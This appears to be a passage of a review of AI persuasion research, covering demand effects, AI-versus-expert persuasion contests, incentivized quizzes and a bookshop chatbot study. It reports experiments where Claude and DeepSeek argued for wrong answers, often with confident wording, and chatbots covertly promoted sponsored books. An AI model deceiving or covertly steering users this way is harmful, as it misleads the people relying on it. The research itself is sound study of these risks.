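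The size of the possible error in a persuasion test depends on whether participants' situation is more like receiving the expectation message or the favour message. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, the error could be about 3 points in the first case and 15 in the second. An error of 15 points would exceed the AI's whole effect in the 2026 experiments.

Comparing the AI with human persuaders suggests a lower ceiling on the effect of demand. The AI moved its targets by 12.9 points, while random crowd workers arguing for the same positions under the same conditions moved theirs by 4.7. If both groups of targets felt equal pressure to agree, and the crowd workers' arguments didn't backfire, demand can account for at most 4.7 points in either group, and at least 8.2 of the AI's points would have another cause. The assumption of equal pressure is the weakest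 part of this estimate, because a target may feel more obliged to agree with a partner who has made an impressive case.

Asking the question beforehand could increase a demand effect by drawing attention to the change the researchers are looking for. But it could also hold the second rating down by giving people an earlier answer to stick to. De Quidt and colleagues cite a warning by Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn that demand effects are probably stronger when the same person takes part in several conditions.

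Their experiment gives some indirect evidence, because some participants made the same choice twice. In the game where people divide a dollar with a stranger, the average amounts given after the two favour messages differed by 19 cents among people who had already made the choice once, and by 18 cents among people who had not. In the investment task the gaps were 24 and 18 cents, and the difference between those gaps could be due to chance. An earlier answer evidently didn't stop people from complying with a request minutes later. But the experiment doesn't show whether the earlier question makes people want to comply when nobody has asked them to.

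To test whether participants are answering to please them, researchers could leave out the first rating for a random half of the targets, since they can calculate the persuasive effect without it.

Researchers could also test directly whether participants answer to please them by telling people in both the persuasion and control groups what result the researchers expect. In an invented example, the average final rating after an AI conversation is 66 among people told that the researchers expect more agreement, and 62 among people told that they expect less. In the control group, the corresponding averages are 53 and 51. The effect of persuasion then lies between 62 − 53 = 9 and 66 − 51 = 15 points. A simpler version gives everyone the same message, so that the control group also knows which answer the researchers hope for. Hackenburg and colleagues don't describe using either method in their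 2026 experiments, so those experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether participants answered to please the researchers.

### What lasting effects show

Hackenburg and colleagues' main argument against demand effects is that some of the persuasion lasted. Their contest between AI and human persuaders ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and in September 2026 they invited all the targets to answer again. In the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people did so, five to ten months after their conversations.

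| Persuasive effect (points) | Straight after | At follow-up | 95% range at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

They argue that inattentive answers, or people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is a reasonable argument that the AI's effect was more than politeness. Someone who moved a slider to be helpful in a chat has little reason to do the same ten months later, with no chatbot present and perhaps no memory of which side the chatbot took.

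The argument is much less informative about the 11 points that disappeared. If all of the original 12.9 points were genuine, people kept about 15% of the effect. If 4 points were demand and vanished completely, the genuine part fell from 8.9 to 1.9 points, and people kept about 21% of it. Both retention rates are plausible, so the follow-up can't distinguish between these explanations. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, but that doesn't prove it came from demand, because their targets may have forgotten the arguments.

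Participants might also repeat an earlier answer to look consistent. Mummolo and Peterson describe a study in which Druckman and Leeper asked their main question only in the last survey, because participants might otherwise have felt pressure to keep their opinions stable. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, asked the same three questions about each issue again in their follow-up. Few people will remember a slider position after ten months, but a few would be enough to produce a small effect. If one person in seven repeated their earlier answer and everyone else returned to where they would have been without the conversation, the AI's effect would be 1.8 points, the humans' 1.0 and the AI's lead 0.8. All three figures fall within the ranges in the table. Repeated answers would preserve any demand effect in the original answers, so in this case the follow-up would add no independent evidence.

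Selective return is a smaller problem for AI's lead over humans than for the absolute effects. About 69% of the original targets came back. Return rates didn't differ between people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for differences in who returned. This supports the 1.5-point lead, but the 1.9-point effect depends on a comparison with the control group. The returning targets don't seem to have been unusually persuadable, since the AI had first moved them about as far as it moved the full samples, but they may still have been unusually eager to help. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't preregistered the follow-up (published a plan for it in advance), although they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

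Another reason the lead is more informative is that any remaining pressure to please cancels out if it was equal in both groups. The 1.5-point lead after most of a year is therefore better evidence of a real difference between the persuaders than the 1.9-point shift is evidence that people really changed their minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues detected no lasting effect in the donation experiment. About four and a half months after the conversation, they gave people a new £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the same charity. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked to professional fundraisers (range: 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more), compared with 14.7 pence more in the original experiment. The new result doesn't show that people first gave to please the researchers, because someone can sincerely want to give once and feel no need to give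 again.

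## Contests between AI and human persuaders

An AI's lead over human persuaders can double or halve depending on which people it competes with. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, sorts persuasive ability into rough tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans at what they do best (such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion), and anything clearly beyond that. "Better than humans" could refer to any of the first three. It could also mean beating a salesperson at selling, or at typing arguments about the state pension.

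### Early opponents and why their results disagree

The first live contests used whoever was available as human persuaders. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), participants held short debates with either another person or GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The researchers also varied how strongly people tend to feel about the topic and whether the opponent knew the participant's demographic details. The human opponents were ordinary online participants with little to gain from winning, so the study compared GPT-4 with the median person at most.

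Hackenburg and Ibrahim objected to using crowd workers as a baseline because their persuasive messages can be poor. In *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Role-Playing Large Language Models and Human Experts*, they compared GPT-4 with professionals in political persuasion in an experiment with 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages rivalled the experts' and were more persuasive on some issues. However, both sides wrote fixed messages, so the experts could not respond to doubts or change their approach.

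AI persuaders can also be compared with campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) recruited 12,988 people in August 2025 and showed some a 30-to-60-second video in favour of in-state college fees for undocumented immigrants. Others heard the same case from one of four chatbots. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. All four chatbots were more persuasive than the video, whereas older models had only matched such advertisements in the group's earlier experiments.

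The experiment also covered the minimum wage, but a fault left the human video blank, so Chen and colleagues used the effect measured in their earlier study. That effect was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they reweighted the earlier results to match the new participants, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The reweighting removed two-fifths of the human effect even though the two samples differed only slightly on the characteristics used, which is a good reason to prefer a baseline measured in the same experiment. The chatbots also presented much more material, writing a median of 614 words per conversation, several times what anyone can say in a minute.

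Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 estimates from the seven papers they found up to May 2025, which had 17,422 participants in total. They converted each estimate to Hedges' *g*, which is the AI's average result minus the humans', divided by the standard deviation and slightly corrected for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier examples, the AI's lead is half a point, and the range runs from about 1 point in the humans' favour to about 2 in the AI's.

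The 12 results behind that average varied widely, and Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. They tested whether the AI model, the subject or the format (a single message or a conversation) explained these differences. None did on its own, but a statistical model that included all three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies.

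This model estimates six coefficients from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted, meaning that it reflects chance features of these particular studies. One warning sign is that it rates the GPT-3 generation as more persuasive than GPT-4. The effects of AI model, format and topic are also hard to separate in these studies. Every GPT-3 comparison used single messages and every Claude comparison used conversations, while the GPT-4 comparisons were either political conversations or health messages.

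Hölbling and colleagues recorded ten features of each study, but not the skill or pay of the human persuaders. These persuaders include Salvi and colleagues' debate opponents, people who earned money for steering others' answers in a quiz, and a campaign advertisement. Differences among them may account for some of the unexplained disagreement between studies, and their average doesn't represent a typical human persuader.

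### Five groups of human persuaders

In their 2026 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested several kinds of human persuader, 295 people in all, under nearly the same conditions. In the three experiments on attitudes, each conversation concerned one of ten policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age or returning museum objects to their countries of origin. Human persuaders and AI models were online at the same time, so either could take the next target. Persuader and target strictly alternated for two to ten turns. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group.

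| Persuaders | Selection, preparation and pay | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Prolific members, not selected for skill | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Best performers in a four-round persuasion contest; tiered cash prizes | about 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Fundraisers on £140 an hour; same tiered prizes; issues seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
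| Elite debaters | World championship debaters; research beforehand, hours of live practice, £1,000 bonuses | about 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | Elite debaters with a coaching tool built around the AI | about 8.8 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive in every comparison, but its lead over the coached debaters was half its lead over random laypeople. The effects marked "about" are the AI's average effect of 12.9 points minus its lead in that comparison.

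The differences among the expert groups are less certain. The 95% range for AI's lead over canvassers, 4.3 to 7.5 points, includes its leads over the tournament winners and the elite debaters. The groups also took part in different experiments, with somewhat different sets of AI models. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the experiments, so this probably matters little for the overall result, but it is a reason not to use the table to rank debaters against fundraisers.

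Hackenburg and colleagues used the tournament to find good persuaders among ordinary people. Some winners of such contests are merely lucky, since a layperson who happens to meet several open-minded targets gets a high score and goes through to the next round. The researchers therefore based the human baseline on new conversations that the winners held in the main experiment, because the tournament scores would have overstated their skill. The winners still did about 2.6 points better than random laypeople, so they had some real skill, and they did about as well as the professional canvassers.

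The 19 canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, but they had gained this experience raising money for charities, while the experiment had them type about policies such as assisted suicide. This mismatch may explain why they did no better despite their experience. Debaters face a similar mismatch, since debating championships reward speeches that impress trained judges. In Linch's terms, both groups were professionals or better, though not at the exact task in the test.

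The pay was meant to rule out the explanation that humans lost because they didn't try. Alongside the prizes, Hackenburg and colleagues used a bonus formula:

*bonus for a conversation = £15 × persuader's effectiveness relative to AI*

If "relative" means a simple ratio, a persuader with the average layperson's effect would earn about £5.50 (15 × 4.7 ÷ 12.9), and one with the average elite debater's effect would earn about £9.70. The formula pays persuaders for exactly what the study measures, so they had no financial reason to aim for anything else, such as being pleasant or giving a balanced account.

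The effect of pay is harder to judge from the table, because the better-paid groups were also more skilled and better prepared. Isolating it would require randomly assigning different bonuses to members of the same group. Still, laziness is an unlikely explanation for the experts' defeat, since they were earning professional rates and competing for substantial prizes.

In these three experiments, every model also received the information-heavy instructions that had worked best in the group's 2025 research. A contest between a carefully instructed AI and an unprepared person partly measures preparation, which is one reason to give more weight to the lower rows of the table. The AI lead is also an average over several models, of which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

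### Whether any individual matched the AI

Human persuaders can do worse than an AI on average even if one of them does better than it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated a separate effect for each persuader, using a statistical model that pulls individual scores towards a common average. The model pulls scores more strongly for persuaders who had fewer conversations, because their scores depend more on luck.

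The canvassers show why this correction is necessary. If they held about 1,000 conversations between them, each had about 53. Suppose that targets' final ratings vary by 20 points for reasons that the model can't predict. The standard error of one canvasser's average, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is then:

*20 ÷ √53 ≈ 2.7 points*

Even if all 19 canvassers were equally persuasive, the luckiest would typically score nearly 12 points, about 5 above the group's average and close to the AI's 12.9. A simple ranking would therefore probably include a canvasser who seemed almost as persuasive as the AI, whether or not any of them really was.

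The same arithmetic makes an exceptional persuader hard to identify. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI outperformed "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit", a claim carefully limited to the people in the study. A few dozen specialists are too few to show what the best human persuaders can do, particularly if exceptional talent is rare and the people who have it earn far more than £140 an hour.

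### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The coaching tool let elite debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own past performance, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI's lead was 4.1 points after coaching, compared with 4.6 points over elite debaters in the first experiment. This half-point difference comes from two successive experiments and is small enough to be chance, so it is weak evidence that coaching helped. If the AI was winning by writing much more than its opponents, seeing its replies would not have helped the debaters much, because they couldn't type fast enough to imitate them.

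Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the AI to human message length and speed. They aimed for an average of 51 words and 92 seconds per message, based on the elite debaters in the first experiment. Software delayed each of the AI's replies by a randomly varying time.

Controlling the length was harder, because the models followed instructions about word counts only loosely. Some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore set each model a new target every day:

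*new target = (debaters' average − share collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)*

"Share collected" is the fraction of the planned sample already complete. For example, if a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. Averaging 45 for the rest would bring its overall average to 51. The method matches only average length, so a debater's messages could still have varied more in length than the AI's.

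Under these limits, the experiment detected no difference between the AI and the coached debaters, though there could be a small one. Slowing and shortening the AI's messages removed roughly the whole 4.1-point advantage it had over this group. With about as many words and as much time as the coached debaters, the AI still did about as well as some of the most skilled and best-prepared people in the study.

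Targets' ratings of their partners changed in a similar way. The constrained AI scored 11.8 points lower than the unconstrained AI on both the strength of its arguments and how much targets thought they had learned, but only 6.8 points lower on feeling understood and 6.4 on enjoyment. Hackenburg and colleagues read this as a sign that the limits mainly reduced the information the AI could provide. However, targets gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have rated the arguments as strong because the arguments had already persuaded them.

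### Skill or volume

Hackenburg and colleagues measured information more directly by using software to extract the checkable claims from every persuader's messages and look them up on the web. An unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and a constrained AI about 12. The constrained AI's messages were more than 80% shorter, but it made only about two-thirds fewer claims. If the conversations had the same number of turns, it made nearly twice as many claims per word. It therefore wasn't simply writing like a debater, and seems to have cut factual claims less than the rest of its text.

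Across the groups of human persuaders and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The figure was similar among humans alone (89%) and versions of the AI alone (90%). The fit is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain, and each additional claim goes with a smaller gain than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If that increase is worth 4.1 points, a doubling is worth about 2.5, and the AI would have to make 74 claims instead of 37 to gain another 2.5 points.

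In an analysis that accounted for the number of claims, human persuaders were only 0.9 points less persuasive than unconstrained AI (range: 3.0 less to 1.1 more). When the analysis included constrained AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (range: 0.1 less to 3.0 more). Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

Those numbers don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. An interested target might ask more questions, hear more facts and also be more willing to change position, even if the facts themselves had no effect. The 89% also describes averages for a small number of groups, and a line can fit a few averages well even if it predicts individual conversations badly. The experimenters did limit the AI, but the limits changed speed and length together. A reply that arrives in a second might keep a target's attention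 better than one that takes a minute and a half, whatever it contains.

In their 2026 American tests, Chen and colleagues gave half of their chatbots the same information-heavy instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had used in 2025, and found no overall benefit. For GPT-4.1, the instructions lowered the persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. These results don't contradict the claim counts, which measured how much information the models provided, not whether they were told to provide it. But they do show that asking an AI for more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

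Whether volume counts as skill depends on what the result is used for. It should count when judging whether to worry about AI systems in text chat, because real systems will have the same speed and knowledge, and hardly any human can make 37 relevant claims about pensions in a quarter of an hour. But the result gives little support to the common fear that AI systems have a special insight into people's weaknesses. An AI with such insight would be expected to beat the debaters at equal length and speed, but the AI tested only matched the coached ones.

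This suggests, roughly, that in other settings the AI's lead should be largest when it can write as much as it likes to someone who will read it all, and smaller when there is a word limit or the reader is impatient. The lead may also depend on the outcome being measured. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

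Claim counts include both true and false statements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. It suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they try to supply more. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A target in a 14-minute chat has little time to check three dozen claims, so a false claim can persuade as well as a true one. Someone with time to look things up might react differently to the same conversation.

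### Persuaders and settings outside the contest

All of these conversations took place in text, which favors the AI because its main advantage is how much it can write. The elite debaters took 95 seconds to type an average message. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, they could have said nearly 240 words in that time, not far short of the 294 in an average AI reply. A voice conversation would also limit the AI to the speed at which people can listen. If volume really is the source of the AI's lead, speech should remove much of it. An AI might still choose its facts better or always have an answer, but testing this would require a spoken contest.

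Face-to-face contact might help human persuaders further. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which professional canvassers produced lasting changes in political attitudes through extended personal conversations. They mention rapport and visible empathy as possible advantages of meeting in person, but they also cite recent studies that raise doubts. These found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and that adding sympathetic listening to a video conversation didn't make it more persuasive. Neither finding settles whether meeting in person makes people more persuasive.

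The experiments also leave out persuaders whom the target already knows, since the humans and the AI were all anonymous strangers. A friend, a doctor or a longtime colleague can rely on a record of good advice, and the target may want to stay on good terms with them. Using strangers removes this human advantage, as well as any advantage an AI assistant could gain from months of daily use.

Salespeople find out what customers want, decide which ones are worth their time, and ask for a commitment. Negotiators can make concessions, threaten to leave or trade one point for another. These methods help little in persuading a stranger to raise their rating of a policy by ten points. The contest closest to professionals' usual work had fundraisers ask for real donations to a charity that their firm had previously worked for. AI won that contest too, but the donations came from a £1 bonus and the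 fundraisers had to type their appeals.

Linch concludes in the title that current AI systems beat professionals in the laboratory but "(probably) not in the world". The experiments are compatible with that view, but also with AI winning in many real-world settings that resemble a text chat.

### Paying the persuader and paying the target

The 2026 attitude experiments paid bonuses to the persuaders but not to the targets, who earned the same fee however much they changed their minds. The persuaders were therefore highly motivated, while the targets had no financial reason to look for weak arguments or reject false ones.

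In the earlier formula, *s × E + d*, paying human persuaders raises *E* on the human side, which makes the comparison with AI fairer, but it does not change *s*, the target's susceptibility. Large cash prizes raise the stakes for the persuaders, so they are not evidence that the targets had much at stake.

If giving targets a reason to resist reduced every persuader's effect by the same proportion, the AI would still win, but by a smaller margin. But it might affect AI and human persuaders differently. Hölbling and colleagues describe the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory in which people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the source's apparent expertise. A long reply full of figures could persuade people in either way. If targets in the 2026 experiments were mainly impressed by the quantity of facts,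 a reason to check them would reduce the AI's persuasiveness more than that of the debaters, who made fewer claims. If targets were weighing the facts and finding them convincing, closer attention could increase the AI's lead. Neither counting the claims nor paying only the persuaders can show which explanation is correct.

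## Experiments that pay or warn the target to resist

A quiz with prizes for accuracy gives the target a reason to resist bad arguments, because believing a false claim lowers the chance of winning. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used such a quiz to give both the persuader and the target a reason to do well.

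Their main experiment had 1,242 American participants from Prolific. Software randomly assigned 354 of them to be persuaders and the other 888 to take a quiz. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some questions were ordinary trivia, and some paired the right answer with an invented one (for example, the choices for the civilisation without a written language were "Incan" and the non-existent "Shiamesh"). Others were short-term forecasts, such as whether an American share index would be higher in two weeks.

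For each question, the software secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. On forecasting questions, where nobody knew the answer yet, persuaders argued that the recent trend would or wouldn't continue. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They had three minutes per question and weren't allowed to search the web. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful persuaders won a £10 bonus on top of their £5 fee.

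Liu and colleagues measured compliance, the share of answers that matched what the persuader had argued for.

| Persuader argued for | Compliance with Claude | Compliance with humans |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

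Compliance rates include wrong answers that people would have given without being persuaded, since people working alone were wrong about 30% of the time. This makes Claude's relative lead over human persuaders look smaller. Excluding the forecasts, people complied with Claude's false arguments 40.0% of the time and with humans' 28.2% of the time, a ratio of 1.4. On the same questions, Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 19 points and humans' by about 9, so Claude's effect was about twice as large.

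Claude's smaller lead in steering people towards right answers is less certain. When Liu and colleagues removed 12 questions that more than 90% of people could answer alone, the remaining lead could have been due to chance. On easy questions, advice can lower accuracy much more than it can raise it, which may also be why deception had the larger effect on accuracy.

### What a right answer was worth

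Of the 708 quiz takers with a partner, 50 won a bonus (7.1%), compared with 25 of the 180 who worked alone (13.9%). The bonus money averaged 71p per quiz taker with a partner, or about 10p per right answer.

A contest doesn't spread the money evenly, though. Suppose every quiz taker with a partner has a 69% chance of getting each question right, which is close to the actual average. About 2.4% would then get all ten right and 11% would get nine. Everyone with ten would win, along with about four in ten of those with nine. One more right answer would be worth nothing to the 64% who would otherwise score seven or less, about £4.20 to someone on eight, and about £5.80 to someone on nine. The average over all quiz takers is about £1.60.

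The bonus was roughly a third of the fee for a half-hour study, so quiz takers had a reason to care about earning it. Liu and colleagues report that participants' messages suggested they considered it significant. But the incentive was weak for anyone who suspected they had already missed three questions, and small compared with what a professional might lose through a serious mistake.

Every quiz taker could win a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show what difference the bonus made. Claude might have misled people much more often without it, or just as often. Comparing the quiz with political surveys can't isolate the bonus's effect, because the quiz also had factual questions, a different measure and a warning that the partner might be unhelpful. People working alone had about twice the chance of winning, so their incentives weren't exactly equal either, though this matters only if participants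 knew the odds.

The bonus does make politeness a less likely explanation for the results, because a quiz taker who picks an answer to please the partner or the researchers gives up some chance of £10. De Quidt and colleagues found that small sums only partly remedy demand effects, but quiz takers would also struggle to guess which answer would please researchers who have just told them the advice may be unhelpful.

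The bonus could raise quiz takers' motivation, but because of the time limit and the ban on web searches, anyone who doubted a claim had to rely on memory. The result therefore applies to people who want to be right and know their partner may mislead them, but who can't look anything up.

### Resistance that grew during the quiz

Compliance with Claude's false arguments fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. When Claude argued for right answers, compliance fell by only 0.45 points per question, which could have been chance. Compliance with human persuaders showed no detectable change over the quiz, whether they argued for right or wrong answers.

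Quiz takers didn't learn the correct answers until the end, so during the quiz they could catch a false claim only if they already knew the right answer. Liu and colleagues compared compliance before and after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance fell from 72.6% before such an episode to 60.5% after it. With human persuaders, it fell from 60.0% to 59.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

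Some of that 12-point fall would probably have happened anyway, because compliance with Claude was declining throughout the quiz. Liu and colleagues also hadn't planned this analysis in advance. But the result fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people were much less likely to follow a consistently wrong AI when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. In both experiments, people seem to have used the errors they saw to judge claims they couldn't check.

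It's unclear why quiz takers who recognised a human persuader's false claims didn't comply less often. Most people who talked to Claude (91%) identified it as an AI, so they may have held errors against a machine that they would have forgiven in a person. However, about half of those who talked to a human wrongly believed they were talking to an AI, and this half complied about as often as the rest. The comparison is too small to rule out an effect of that belief, but it suggests that something in Claude's messages mattered more.

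Repetition is one possible explanation. Liu and colleagues used a later Claude model to count repetitive rhetorical patterns, which averaged 5.3 per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for human persuaders. After several questions, a quiz taker may start to recognise these patterns as a technique.

Confident wording seems to have contributed to Claude's advantage. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than humans did, and compliance was higher in conversations with a higher density of these words. In Liu and colleagues' statistical analysis, this wording accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for humans, but the contribution of length was no longer statistically clear once the analysis included wording. Nobody randomly varied either feature, so the apparent effect of wording may be due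 to something else about Claude's messages. If confident wording did cause some of the effect, even people with money at stake judged claims partly by how sure the persuader sounded.

A second experiment, with 559 new participants, used DeepSeek v3 and gave a weaker result. On the types of question that both experiments included, overall compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek, 67.2% with Claude and 59.3% with the human persuaders. DeepSeek outperformed the humans only when arguing for wrong answers, where compliance was 34.7% against 28.2%. The second experiment had no human persuaders, so this comparison is between participants recruited for different studies. The evidence that DeepSeek misled people is stronger, because the experiment included a group who took the quiz alone. DeepSeek's false arguments lowered accuracy by 17.5 points compared with that group. The quiz included questions about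 investments and conspiracy theories.

### Changing what a wrong answer costs

Researchers have to vary payment within one experiment to learn its effect. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that a language model was likely to make up, and the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Participants could answer each question or decline to.

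Three of their five experiments, with 2,508 participants in total, varied the stakes. A random half of participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. The other half had no money at stake. Within each half, only some participants had access to the AI's advice. They could ask for it in experiments A and B in the table below, and it appeared automatically in experiment C.

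| Experiment | Money at stake | Requests for advice (out of 6) | Right answers with AI | Right answers without AI | Declined with AI | Declined without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 5.44 | 10% | 28% | 1% | 17% |
| A | Yes | 4.93 | 17% | 33% | 2% | 21% |
| B | No | 5.27 | 11% | 28% | 2% | 32% |
| B | Yes | 4.53 | 16% | 27% | 8% | 41% |
| C | No | automatic | 7% | 27% | 1% | 35% |
| C | Yes | automatic | 14% | 27% | 7% | 39% |

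People asked for advice less often and gave more right answers when money was at stake. The harm done by bad advice is the gap between right answers without AI and with it. Stakes cut that gap by about a third in two experiments, from 17 points to 11 in experiment B and from 20 to 13 in experiment C. In experiment A, they made no clear difference to the gap, because people without AI also did better when money was at stake. Participants in A read about the payments only once, whereas those in B and C saw a reminder with every question.

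Experiment C is the closest to persuasion, because participants saw the advice whether they wanted it or not. Right answers rose from 7% to 14% when money was at stake, so some people must have rejected wrong advice. This is some of the most direct evidence that stakes reduce *s*, the target's susceptibility in the earlier formula, *s × E + d*.

The parallel with persuasion is limited because the AI gave a short answer and didn't argue for it, respond to doubts or try to mislead anyone. It was also so unreliable that any reason to ignore it would have improved people's scores, so the experiments can't show whether stakes help people tell good advice from bad or make them trust all advice less.

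Stakes also didn't fix most of the problem. In experiment C, participants with money at stake declined to answer 7% of the time when they saw the AI advice and 39% when they didn't. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the advice would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments confirmed this. They also describe earlier work by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident, and incentives didn't eliminate this pattern.

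### Saving effort and trusting the wrong source

A model by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, helps to explain why stakes reduce reliance on AI and why they may not reduce it enough. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out their own, which takes effort. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong answer brings a penalty. The expected payoffs are:

*accept = AI's chance of being right × reward − AI's chance of being wrong × penalty*

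*work it out = own chance of being right × reward − own chance of being wrong × penalty − effort*

Accepting pays at least as well when:

*AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)*

The last term is the accuracy a person can sensibly give up to save effort. Suppose someone would be right 70% of the time, values the effort at 4 cents, and faces a reward and a penalty of 10 cents each. The last term is then 4 ÷ 20, or 20 percentage points, so it makes sense to accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 50% of the time. If the reward and penalty rise to $1 each, the term shrinks to 2 points and the AI has to be right at least 68% of the time. If there is no reward or penalty, saving even a little effort is a reason to accept the AI's answer.

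This calculation assumes that people know how reliable the AI is. When stakes are higher, people are less likely to follow advice just to save effort. But someone who wrongly believes that the AI is right 95% of the time should still follow it, however much is at stake. A deceptive persuader can therefore succeed against a highly motivated target by creating false trust.

The film experiments suggest that false trust was common. In experiment A, participants with money at stake and access to advice gave their answers an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If that were their true chance of being right, answering would have earned them an average of nearly 5 cents per question:

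*(0.735 × 10) − (0.265 × 10) = 4.7 cents*

Participants with AI advice got 17% of the questions right, declined to answer 2% and got the other 81% wrong, so they lost an average of 6.4 cents per question. Participants without AI lost only about 1.3 cents, partly because they declined to answer more often. Those with AI advice kept answering because they thought they were probably right, and the penalty for wrong answers didn't correct that belief.

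Holstein and colleagues also tested whether rewarding independent work reduces reliance on AI. They asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted images with help from an AI system. A standard scheme paid 6p for every right answer, however the person reached it. A second scheme paid 3p for a right answer and 3p more if the person had worked it out independently. A third paid 6p extra for independent work, but only on images for which the AI had low confidence. Participants could earn at most £1.80 under each scheme.

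The targeted bonus reduced overreliance, which means accepting AI advice when one would have done better alone, and made final decisions more accurate. The bonus that applied to every image encouraged some people to pursue the payment at the expense of accuracy. So a payment's design matters as well as its size. A general reward for resisting AI can encourage people to reject good advice, and a bonus targeted by the AI's confidence works only if that confidence is reported honestly. A manipulative system might report high confidence when it was wrong.

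### Warnings to shoppers

A warning can change how much a target trusts the persuader without changing what the target stands to lose. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) is a theory of how people cope with attempts to influence them. As *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises it, people reinterpret such an attempt once they recognise the tactic. For example, shoppers who hear "only two left in stock" may hurry to buy unless they recognise a sales technique and wonder whether it's true. Related research suggests that advance warnings can also prompt people to think of counter-arguments.

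A warning should therefore work best when it helps people recognise persuasion as it happens. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a warning in an online bookshop. In the study, 2,012 people who regularly read e-books each chose one book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

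Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. Others used a chatbot running on one of five recent language models.

| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
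| Promoting chatbot, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Promoting chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The overall score is the average across participants.

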